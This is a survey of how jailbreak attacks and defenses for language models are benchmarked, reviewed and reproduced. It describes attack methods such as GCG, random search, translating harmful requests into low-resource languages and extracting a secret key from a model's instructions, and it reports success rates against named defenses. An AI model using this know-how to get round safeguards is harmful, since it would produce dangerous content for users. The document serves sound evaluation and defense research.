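JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless requests help expose defenses that refuse too much, and JailbreakBench flags any defense that makes a model refuse more than 90% of them. JailbreakBench reports an attack's average number of queries and tokens alongside its ASR. Its public leaderboard runs on code from RobustBench, a similar platform for image classifiers. Researchers who submit an attack or defense may not use the benchmark's judge inside their method.

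Chao and colleagues standardized how researchers test defenses but chose not to standardize the attacks, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defense to the next. This makes the leaderboard more useful for finding weaknesses than for ranking attack methods. They also ran GCG and the *Twenty Queries* attack with default settings, while the random-search attack used a hand-refined prompt template. This difference in tuning makes the comparison unequal, although it may not explain all of the random-search attack's very large lead on Llama 2.

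The two benchmarks also differ in basic conditions. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens by default and uses a different judge, so an ASR from one cannot serve as the baseline for an ASR from the other.

### What has been added since

Researchers still use the 2024 benchmarks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standardized framework, and Mu's 2026 comparison of judges included the one from JailbreakBench. Newer projects mostly specify conditions that the older ones left open. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, for example, gives all methods in a subcategory the same query limit, whereas JailbreakBench lets attackers choose their own settings.

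The most ambitious extension is Security Cube, by Xu and colleagues. They compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone. They then tested 13 attacks and five defenses, using ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One of their new measures shows whether an attack's success is concentrated on a few models. To calculate it, they divide the ASR on each of the $N$ models by the sum of all $N$ ASRs. If the results are $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the concentration is

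$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_N^2.$$

An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on one model and never on two others gets 1, the highest possible value. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time on all three gets 1/3, the lowest possible value for three models. An attack that succeeds only 3% of the time on all three also gets 1/3, so the measure is informative only when reported with the ASR.

Xu and colleagues' measure of stability is less convincing because it captures differences between requests better than differences between runs. They repeat an attack several times on each request, calculate a success rate for each request, and treat a low standard deviation of those rates as a sign of stability. By this measure, an attack that always works on half of the requests and never on the other half would look very unstable, although it gives the same result every time. An attack would count as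 stable if it had a 50% chance of success on every request, even though nobody could predict its next result.

### Why old attacks flatter a defense

Defense papers often report how well a defense blocks a fixed set of known attacks. JailbreakBench shows how much a defense's measured success depends on which attacks are in the set. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna with no defense and with three defenses. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt, the perplexity filter rejects improbable text, and Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains.

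| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| *Twenty Queries* attack | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| hand-written prompt | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

A team that tested only GCG would rank the perplexity filter first and Erase-and-Check last. Against the other three attacks, however, the filter does almost nothing and Erase-and-Check is by far the best defense. Xu and colleagues measure the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defense prevents, and on that measure the filter scores 96% against GCG and 0% against *Twenty Queries*.

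Even the full table makes the defenses look stronger than they are. Chao and colleagues found the prompts on the undefended model and reused them unchanged, which they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation. Nobody designed those prompts to get past these defenses, but the defenders could study the old attacks and design against them. A filter that blocks 200 known prompts word for word would reduce the ASR on those prompts to zero, yet an attacker could get past it by rewording one of them.

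A low score on old attacks therefore gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that new attacks often have the least trouble with the very defenses that stop almost everything in public benchmarks. A model that has overfitted to familiar examples may still be partly useful in most of machine learning, but a security defense faces attackers who will look for unfamiliar ones.

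More random tests would not solve the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

### What an adaptive evaluation involves

In an adaptive evaluation, researchers try to defeat the particular defense in front of them. Guidance for image classifiers and language models agrees on the main steps:

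1. **State what the attacker knows.** The attacker should know how the defense works, because its design will probably leak. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a random key, if it is easy to replace and users cannot work it out from the system's answers.
2. **Find out why existing attacks fail.** The defense may have removed the weakness, or it may only have disrupted the attack's search. With image classifiers, some defenses hid the gradients that attackers followed, although the adversarial pictures were still there.
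3. **Change the attack accordingly.** It should take the whole defense into account, including any filters, and concentrate on the part that matters most.
4. **Check that the attack is working properly.** It should succeed on the undefended model. If doubling the effort still raises the success rate, the researchers have stopped too early.
5. **Combine the results for each request.** A defense fails on a request if any attack within the threat model succeeds.

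The last step can make a large difference. Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_i(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a).$$

If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, with no overlap, the defense has failed on 60. Reporting either attack alone would give 30. Each additional attack also gives the judge more chances to count a failed attempt as a success, so people should check the counted successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

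Evaluators should also stay within the threat model the defenders state. If the defenders claim to stop text-prompt attacks, an attack that changes the model's weights may be interesting, but it does not refute their claim.

An unsuccessful adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. Authors know their own defense better than anyone, but they have little reason to break it before the deadline. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking it by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same. In their view, an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, only show that a serious attempt failed to break it.

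### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers working on image classifiers adopted this standard within a few years. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that almost no defenses had faced adaptive attacks in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes researchers quickly taking up the practice.

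Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance partly for reviewers. They began its long checklist by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly. They warned that a useless defense could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defenses did not pass them all.

Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defenses published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, nearly all of which had undergone some kind of adaptive test, and got past every one. Often the defense's authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools and generally simpler attacks than the original papers had tried. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive evaluation, so when a paper reports an "adaptive attack", reviewers still have to ask what the authors adapted.

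Many researchers dropped the standard when they moved on to language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, most defense papers now use old prompts or run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. They consider this worse than the practice in image classifier research a decade ago. One reason may be that automatic attacks work less well on text than on images. In a selected set of tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%, but the human figure combines the results of over 500 participants in a competition. Few academic teams could organise such a competition for each new defense.

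The conferences' written rules only indirectly support reviewers who expect an adaptive test, which is a test by someone who knows the defense. USENIX asks for four things in a threat model, but none is explicitly an adaptive test, and NeurIPS's scoring criteria are even more general. Reviewers can treat a missing adaptive test as a lack of evidence for the paper's claims, but they have to know the standard from the research literature. Nobody seems to have surveyed which conferences' guides mention adaptive tests by name.

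Review procedures may also discourage reviewers from asking for an adaptive evaluation. CVPR and ICLR tell reviewers to keep their requests for new experiments small, but a serious adaptive evaluation could take weeks. Reviewers who notice that one is missing may have to choose between rejecting the paper and accepting it without one. At ACM CCS, a minor revision might leave enough time for a small adaptive evaluation.

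### The difficulty of ranking defenses

*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports on a week-long meeting of security, NLP and machine learning researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in November 2025. A working group on benchmarks, whose members included Andriushchenko and Grosse, agreed that defenses need to be tested against strong adaptive attacks. But such an attack fits only one defense in one setting, so the results are hard to compare.

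Suppose one team spends two weeks attacking defense A and succeeds on 60% of requests, while another spends two days on defense B and succeeds on 30%. Defense B may be stronger, or it may have faced a weaker attack. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use their figures to rank the 12 defenses they tested.

Equal budgets would make a ranking fairer. The Dagstuhl group encourages researchers to measure how much money and time an attack takes, but cautions against artificially restricting benchmarks by limiting either. Nasr and colleagues set no tight budget because they want to know whether a defense works at all. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day. Someone choosing between two imperfect filters might still want to know which one takes longer to break.

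The group also worries that companies will train their models on public benchmarks, raising scores without improving security. It recommends keeping the test software fixed but changing the requests, running several adaptive versions of each attack, and regularly publishing new benchmarks. Its members found that many requests in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, so a smaller, well-chosen set might give nearly the same information. The money saved could pay for more adaptive attacks. If the requests change, however, this year's scores would no longer be directly comparable with last year's.

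### Do the four families expect different things?

There is little evidence that vision and machine learning conferences prefer higher leaderboard scores, security conferences prefer tests on real systems, and NLP conferences prefer human evaluation.

Conferences' written rules partly contradict the impression that reviewers expect papers to top leaderboards. CVPR tells reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it fails to beat the best results, and NeurIPS values new insight into existing methods. Conferences may have written these rules because reviewers were demanding higher scores, but the rules don't show how often reviewers demand them of jailbreak papers.

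The number of target models varies at least as much within a field as between fields. Of four benchmark papers, the two from machine learning conferences had the highest and lowest numbers. HarmBench (ICML) covered 33 models and defenses, and JailbreakBench (NeurIPS) covered four models. Security Cube (IEEE symposium) covered ten models and JailbreakRadar (ACL) covered nine.

Security conferences have the clearest written preference for realistic attacks, since USENIX Security and CCS both ask authors to address practicality. But only a fifth of security conference papers on machine learning attacks and defenses from 2019 to 2021 included experiments on real systems. Those papers predate the current rules and most jailbreak research, so the share may have risen.

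ACL Rolling Review's warning about unproven judges fits the impression that NLP conferences expect human evaluation more than security conferences do. Two of the best-known papers don't fit it, since Shen and colleagues used human judges for a CCS paper and Zeng and colleagues used a commercial chat model for an ACL paper. However, two papers are too few to show what either field usually does.

### Has jailbreaking become a contest?

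The strongest complaint about comparisons in attack papers is Rando's, that too many papers only improve slightly on known attacks. He made it in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a poster at ICLR 2025 and the essay that likened the field to the ImageNet competition. The complaint is an expert's impression, and he gives no count. Xu and colleagues' review of 34 attacks offers some support, since it found that many attacks reuse fixed patterns designed by people.

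In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker makes a program write past the end of its reserved memory. He writes that after the classic paper on the subject, academics did not publish hundreds of papers on slightly different overflows, and that the influential work introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit or prevent them.

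He would accept a jailbreak paper at a main conference if it defeated a model or defense that someone had claimed was robust, or if it explored a new kind of system or input. Another fictional scenario or way of encoding a request would not be enough. A small change that gets around a company's latest fix would not be enough either, since researchers already know that such fixes leave the underlying weakness in place.

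New attacks arguably still expose weaknesses that nobody has tested for. Programmers understand why a buffer overflow works and can often tell which variants a fix will stop, but nobody understands safety training that well, so even a trivial-looking variant of an attack may reveal that a fix covers only the examples its developers had seen. Nasr and colleagues carefully adapted existing attack ideas and broke defenses with reported attack success rates near zero.

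Their work also meets Rando's own condition, because those defenses came with claims of robustness. The disagreement is mainly about attacks on targets that nobody has claimed are robust. Some of Rando's colleagues pointed out that authors are poor judges of their own paper's importance and that reviewers should help judge it. A reviewer can start by asking which claim about a model or defense the new attack disproves, and a five-point gain over GCG on an old, undefended model doesn't disprove any.

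## Code, data and disclosure requirements

A reviewer who doubts that a new jailbreak beats GCG could run both, but would need the new attack's code, the harmful requests, the exact version of the target model, the sampling settings, and the judge with its instructions. Conferences differ on whether authors must submit these artifacts, whether they must publish them, and whether anyone tests them.

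### Available, functional, reproduced

Artifact evaluation committees check whether an artifact is available to the public from a permanent archive, whether it is functional, meaning that it runs and has adequate documentation, and whether the paper's main results can be reproduced with it. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors submitted 114 artifacts to USENIX Security in 2022, when participation was optional. The committee found 107 available and 98 functional, and it reproduced the results of 65.

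Even the last of these checks covers only one of the four ways a jailbreak claim can hold up. In the invented example of the apologising model, a committee would have called the second team's rerun a reproduction even though the keyword judge had missed 40 successes.

### Security: publish or explain

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced an open science policy for the 2025 symposium, requiring authors to share their results or explain why they couldn't. According to USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, failure to share later meant immediate rejection, even for a conditionally accepted paper.

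For 2027, USENIX requires an "Open Science" appendix in every submission, with anonymous links to the artifacts or an explanation of why authors cannot provide them. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload the files and may not change them afterwards. If the paper is accepted, its authors must publish everything that can be public, and the artifact evaluation committee checks that they have. Authors can also ask that committee to run the code and try to reproduce the results.

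Under the 2026 instructions for the availability check, at least two committee members compare each artifact with the one submitted for review. USENIX recommends the archive Zenodo and does not accept the code-sharing site GitHub as a permanent host. This is a large change, since Olszewski and colleagues found 95% of the artifacts for older papers on GitHub. In the first cycle of 2026, final papers were due on 15 January, and the committee announced on 11 March whose results it had reproduced in the optional checks, so a failed rerun could keep authors from getting a badge but could no longer affect acceptance.

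In 2026, ACM CCS requires any paper that depends on an implementation, experiment or dataset to provide artifacts at the review stage, unless the authors justify their absence. Reviewers may reject a paper if they cannot evaluate a central claim without the missing material. Authors who discover after the deadline that their artifacts and paper do not match must withdraw the paper and cannot correct it. CCS expects authors to share artifacts where they can, but its call does not require a public copy for acceptance, whereas USENIX does. Artifact evaluation after acceptance is optional.

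The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy "strongly" encourages artifacts for 2027 but does not require them, and it forbids changes after the paper deadline. It has a committee to test them. The symposium's *Accepted Artifacts* lists artifacts from 2026 that passed all three checks. Xu and colleagues deposited the code and benchmarks of their jailbreak study on Zenodo for the 2026 evaluation.

USENIX has stopped taking replication submissions for 2027. A team that reruns ten published jailbreaks can still submit there with a systematization of knowledge paper, but only if it offers new insight. CCS does not accept systematizations. USENIX now makes reruns much easier, but researchers have less reason to do them because a plain rerun is hard to publish at the conference where the original appeared.

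### Machine learning, NLP and vision: checklists

NeurIPS relies mainly on authors' own statements. Every paper must include a checklist on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Chairs reject papers without a checklist before review. Authors can answer "no" to the question about code, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a closed model, this can mean limited access, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. A paper attacking a commercial chatbot could probably meet this requirement by fully describing the procedure.

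Reviewers at NeurIPS, like those at CVPR and ICLR, don't have to look at the code that authors submit as supplementary material. In its code guidelines, NeurIPS asks for a self-contained program that runs, but the guidelines don't include a step where anyone runs it. The rules are stricter in the evaluations and datasets track, which is the natural place for a jailbreak benchmark. Authors there must submit data and code by the full paper deadline.

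Conference size probably explains some of this. Submissions to NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the general AI conference AAAI grew by 169% between 2018 and 2023, according to *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024). A committee that reran every accepted paper would need a great deal of labour and computing power.

ACL Rolling Review has a longer checklist for NLP papers, covering risks, licences, computing budget and experimental settings. Authors must also say whether their paper makes clear if a number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs, which is particularly relevant to jailbreak research. The checklist has no question about code release. As at NeurIPS, authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, but editors reject papers whose authors systematically fail to answer. Since EMNLP 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced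 in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conferences have published the completed checklists with the papers, so readers can compare the answers with the text.

| Conference or service | What authors must provide | Check that artifacts are public | Check that they run and give the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | artifacts or an explanation; publication of whatever can be public | required | optional |
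| ACM CCS 2026 | artifacts for reviewers or a justification | optional | optional |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | nothing, but artifacts strongly encouraged | committee in 2026 | committee in 2026 |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | checklist and some way to reproduce the results | none in the rules | none in the rules |
| ACL Rolling Review | checklist | none in the checklist | none in the checklist |

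### When the artifact is an attack

In most of computer science, publishing code takes some effort but harms nobody. But a script that reproduces an attack success rate of 80% also gives anyone who runs it harmful answers to 80 out of 100 requests. Researchers need that script to test their defenses, and anyone who doubts the 80% figure needs it to check the result.

The security conferences let authors withhold material that would be dangerous to release. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact, but still asks authors to give the material to reviewers in confidence. CCS accepts the danger of releasing an attack too early as a reason, and suggests a partial or redacted version that still lets reviewers assess the method. For 2026, USENIX told authors to put sensitive files in an archive with restricted access and to publish the rest. Reviewers had to agree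 with the reasons for withholding anything. ACL Rolling Review also mentions restricted release, and suggests providing defenses along with attacks.

Authors can usually release some parts of a jailbreak artifact and withhold others, because the parts carry different risks. The judge's code and instructions are fairly harmless, and they let other researchers see exactly what counted as a success. The model's responses may contain dangerous instructions, but a few approved researchers could relabel the responses and find the judge's mistakes without running the attack. Researchers need the attack itself only to repeat it or to test a defense against it.

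Restricted access lets authors decide who gets it, and they have little reason to respond quickly to an applicant who hopes to refute them. Olszewski and colleagues found a handful of papers whose code was available only on request, and they had been waiting months for some of it.

How much it helps to withhold attack code and prompts depends on the target. Releasing an attack on an open model adds little risk, because people can already retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An attack on a commercial chatbot is more dangerous until the company fixes the weakness. But if the preprint already contains the working prompts, leaving them out of the official artifact mainly makes the paper harder to check.

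### Telling the company, and ethics review

The IEEE symposium has the most definite disclosure rule. Authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must tell the vendor by the rebuttal deadline, and the symposium recommends doing so before submission. Those who haven't must explain why and describe their plans. Reviewers may treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject. The rule covers any vulnerability in a deployed system, so it presumably applies to jailbreaks of commercial chatbots.

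NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's own disclosure procedure. CCS gives disclosure as an example of the steps an ethics section should discuss. ACL Rolling Review asks authors about the risks of their work, with adversarial attacks as one example, but does not ask whether they informed a vendor. Disclosure achieves less with an open model because the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

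Disclosure can also make a result harder to check. If a company blocks the attack within weeks, an artifact committee that tries it three months later will see it fail. The researchers then lose the chance to show that their reported result was right, even though they followed the rules and protected users.

USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for 2027, though it strongly encourages one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects papers that use established research methods to need little ethical discussion, and this might apply to a paper that tests known jailbreaks on open models. CCS still requires an appendix if a paper raises potential ethical concerns, and warns that approval from a university's ethics board is not strictly necessary and not always enough.

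At the IEEE symposium, reviewers can refer difficult papers to a research ethics committee drawn from the program committee. The ethics committee may recommend that the chairs reject the paper. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers comment on difficult papers but cannot reject them, although the program chairs can do so in extreme cases.

People who label responses in jailbreak studies may have to read unpleasant material. ACL Rolling Review asks for the full instructions given to these workers, including any disclaimers about risk, and says they should ideally be warned about offensive content. Its checklist has no similar item about warning the paper's readers.

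### How often published code works

Olszewski and colleagues ran the largest test of artifacts from the main security conferences. They collected 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 that trained and evaluated a machine learning model on any security problem. Two people reviewed each paper and searched for its code, including on the authors' websites. The team tried to run everything it found. It spent up to an hour repairing each artifact, trained models for at most ten hours, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The study took about eight person-years.

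About 60% of the 744 papers had no code. Of the code for the other 298, 56% would not run, 20% gave the published results and 4% gave different ones. Most of the rest ran but lacked a parameter, file or output needed for a comparison. For example, one program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". Overall, the team reproduced the results of about 8% of the papers. The share of artifacts that failed to run was similar at all four conferences, between 49% and 61%.

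Some of the 92% of results that were not reproduced may still be correct. Nobody could test the papers without code, and an hour is little time to repair a program from 2014 that depends on unmaintained software. Reproducing a result also doesn't prove it correct, since code with a serious error will produce the same false result again.

The study gives mixed evidence on artifact committees. USENIX set up its committee in 2020, and the share of papers with code was not significantly higher from that year on than before ($p = 0.068$). But the comparison pooled USENIX with three conferences that had no such committee in those years, so it could easily have missed an improvement at USENIX. Code that had gone through the USENIX committee seemed to run more often, though the sample was too small for a statistical test. When the team followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from 2022, it agreed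 with the committee's badges for 15. The disagreements came mostly from missing permissions and outdated software packages.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 and, as Olszewski and colleagues report, succeeded with 62%. This rate is far higher than the one for security papers, but the two measure different things. Raff wrote new programs from the papers' descriptions without using the original code, so his figure measures how often a paper explains its method well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether the original code still worked. A paper could easily pass one test and fail the other, so the comparison cannot show that machine learning papers are more reliable than security papers.

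Machine learning conferences have also used volunteers. For ICLR 2018, organisers set up a challenge to reproduce submitted papers, and most participants were students doing it as a course project, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Language models may take over some of this work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) tested parts of its toolkit on the security papers that Olszewski and colleagues had assessed by hand.

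### Why jailbreak results decay

All the papers in that study predate the research on jailbreaking chatbots. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined more recent work. It covered all 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 at the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences that relied on language models for security research or studied the models' own security. Fifteen researchers looked for nine pitfalls, and two of them read each paper independently before comparing their judgments. They did not run the code, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Olszewski and colleagues. About half of the papers were on the security or safety of the models themselves, and only some of those were about jailbreaks.

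Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common, in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to identify the model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. None of these papers discussed the problem. In 47.2% of all papers, authors drew conclusions about models they had not tested. Agreement between the readers was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55, so the percentages are approximate.

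Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the version of a model matters. They put a secret key in the model's instructions and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the response. Extracting a harmless key is not quite a jailbreak, but success can be judged without error. Attacks succeeded in 4.63% of attempts on one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the next. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have meant either version. The increase also shows that old attacks do not necessarily become less effective when a company updates its model.

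Open models are more stable, since anyone can keep a copy, but the copies differ. Many people use quantized models, which store each number with fewer bits to fit on smaller computers. Evertz and colleagues obtained CodeLlama 7B from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The full models were almost equally vulnerable, at 18.21% and 19.39%, but with 4-bit quantization the rates were 15.49% and 58.16%.

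The judge can change as well. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts, testing three versions of the model. One version detected 82% of the hateful posts and another detected 41%. If two versions of a jailbreak judge detected successful attacks at these rates and never mistook a failure for a success, an attack that worked on half of all requests would score 41% with the first version and about 21% with the second, with no change in the attack or the target.

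Even if nothing changes, chance limits how closely a rerun can match. In the earlier example of 100 requests and a true success rate of 50%, one measured rate has a standard error of five percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1.$$

About 44% of honest reruns would differ from the original result by more than five points. A committee that allowed a difference of only five points would fail many correct papers, so it needs to base its tolerance on the number of requests and, if possible, on how much the results vary across repeated runs.

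Research on things that change over time may not be exactly reproducible even with the same code, data and set-up, according to *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida. For example, a jailbreak of a chatbot cannot be repeated once the company has withdrawn that chatbot.

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the model's exact version, date of access, quantization and settings, and checking a sample of the judge's labels by hand. Even with these details, other researchers can't repeat an attack once the model has been withdrawn. If the original researchers archived every response and verdict, with restricted access where necessary, others can still read what the model wrote and decide for themselves how often the attack worked.

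## Which attack claims hold up

Researchers who repeat a published jailbreak under its original conditions usually get a similar attack success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers, with success rates that averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

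Repeatable rates can still be wrong, and several well-known claims look weaker once researchers read the responses closely or try other models.

### Thirty attacks, repeated

Fang and colleagues had language models write a program for each of 30 attacks, based on the paper describing it. For 22 of the attacks, the language models could also read the original code. The researchers then ran each program against one target model from the original paper, matching the requests and settings as closely as they could. The target was a GPT model in all but one case.

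Eighteen of the 30 rates came within five points of the published figure. Of all 30, 14 were higher, 14 were lower and two were identical, so the mean difference is close to zero largely because the differences cancel out. Their average size is more informative. It is 5.9 points after recalculating three differences that do not match the rates printed beside them in the paper, slightly more than the printed differences give.

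Chance could explain much of this. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 80%, two independent runs would differ by about 6.4 percentage points on average.

Still, the study's averages are weaker evidence about jailbreak research in general than they appear to be. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which excluded any paper that used only its own requests. They kept the original judge where feasible, but for three attacks they replaced human judges with GPT-4o.

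The team also treated low results differently from high ones. When an attack's rate was more than ten points below the published one, another language model searched the program for mistakes and tried to repair it. Six attacks, which had fallen short by 16.2 points on average, went through this step, and it helped five of them. Four other attacks came out more than ten points too high, but the team had no equivalent step for those. Without the repairs, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about 1.8 points below the published rates.

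Fang and colleagues don't say how many eligible papers they tried or whether they gave up on any. If they dropped attacks they couldn't get to work, the remaining 30 would make jailbreak papers look more repeatable than they are.

### What the original code adds

In a test on five attacks, reading the official code raised the reproductions' average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The papers had reported an average of 77.0%, so the reproductions went from 10.5 points below the published figure to 9.3 points above it, which is hardly any closer. The five attacks are not a random sample, since the team chose some of them because their reproductions had exceeded the published rates by the most.

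The full set of 30 attacks shows a similar pattern. The 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, and the eight without code averaged 4.5 points below. The average absolute difference was 6.2 points with code and 5.2 without. These results don't test whether the original code works, because the language models read it without running it.

A poor reproduction can also be the reproducer's fault. When Fang and colleagues replaced the language model that planned the programs with a different one, the success rate of one attack fell from 100% to 46%. Someone who saw only the 46% might have concluded that the original paper was wrong. Even a faithful reproduction can differ from the published figure. The team compared four of its programs with the originals by hand and found that all four preserved the attack's mechanism, yet one scored 13.5 percentage points above the published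 rate.

### Repeatability by venue

The table groups the 30 attacks by where their papers appeared. The averages are this report's own calculations from the rates that Fang and colleagues list. The venues come from their reference list, except for *Twenty Queries*, which is counted here as a SaTML paper. Conferences may since have accepted some of the papers in the last row.

| Venue family | Attacks | Mean difference from published ASR (points) | Mean absolute difference (points) |
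|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 8 | +8.3 | 8.5 |
| machine learning | 5 | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| SaTML | 1 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| security | 0 | – | – |
| vision | 0 | – | – |
| preprint only | 16 | −2.8 | 5.7 |

Apart from the single SaTML attack, the reproduced rates for attacks from machine learning papers were closest to the published ones, and all five were slightly lower. The average difference for NLP depends heavily on one paper, whose two attacks scored 20.0 and 16.4 points higher than published. Without them, the average falls to +5.0 points. A higher result doesn't count against the original paper. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain partly to their own program, which retried failed attempts more persistently.

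Thirteen attacks from ten papers are too few to show that NLP and machine learning papers really differ. The study covered only text attacks, which explains the lack of vision papers. The lack of security papers is harder to explain, though limiting the study to two sets of requests may have excluded some.

### Requests in low-resource languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 and translated its responses back into English. The requests succeeded 1% of the time in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in four low-resource languages, and needed only one to work, would have succeeded 79% of the time. The paper won a best paper award at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, according to Brown CS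 (2024), the researchers' own department.

People, rather than a keyword search, labelled the responses. They counted a success if GPT-4 engaged with the request and stayed on topic, whether or not the response was useful. They put nonsensical responses, which were 30% of those in Zulu, in a separate category. In the abstract, however, Yong and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 gave users "actionable items" 79% of the time.

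In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024), Bowen, Emmons and colleagues recall being excited by the Scots Gaelic result and trying to reproduce it. They give the details in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (NeurIPS 2024). Yong and colleagues had printed only the beginning of a response to a request about explosives. The StrongREJECT team sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 and printed three full responses. All three began much like the original but contained no useful information about explosives. Overall, the team describes the responses it got as vacuous or incoherent.

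This retest casts more doubt on the word "actionable" than on the 43% figure. The team did not relabel the original 520 responses, and the original definition counts a vague response as a success if it stays on topic, though such a response is of little use to an attacker who wants instructions. The judge comparison by Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since for most of the translated requests they read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

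The StrongREJECT team suspected that jailbreaks often make a model less capable while making it more willing. To separate the two effects, it ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks:

- It applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would answer anyway, so a worse response had to come from a loss of ability.
- It applied them to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. A lower score again meant a loss of ability.

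In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers, so counting refusals can make an attack look more effective than it is. On 1,361 human-labeled responses, a keyword judge overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT judge overestimated it by 0.01.

On StrongREJECT, most of the 37 jailbreaks scored well below the success rates reported in their papers. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because StrongREJECT gives partial credit and the papers usually counted each response as a success or a failure. Many individual claims were exaggerated, but the general claim that GPT-4o could be jailbroken was true. An attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o.

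### The language weakness on later models

Yong and colleagues also claimed more broadly that safety training in English carries over poorly to languages with little training data. This claim has held up better than their Scots Gaelic example, although translation alone may no longer be enough. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested plain harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 4% of the requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8% in Bengali. With one existing jailbreak added, the rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. The paper did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, so it does not directly retest the 2023 result.

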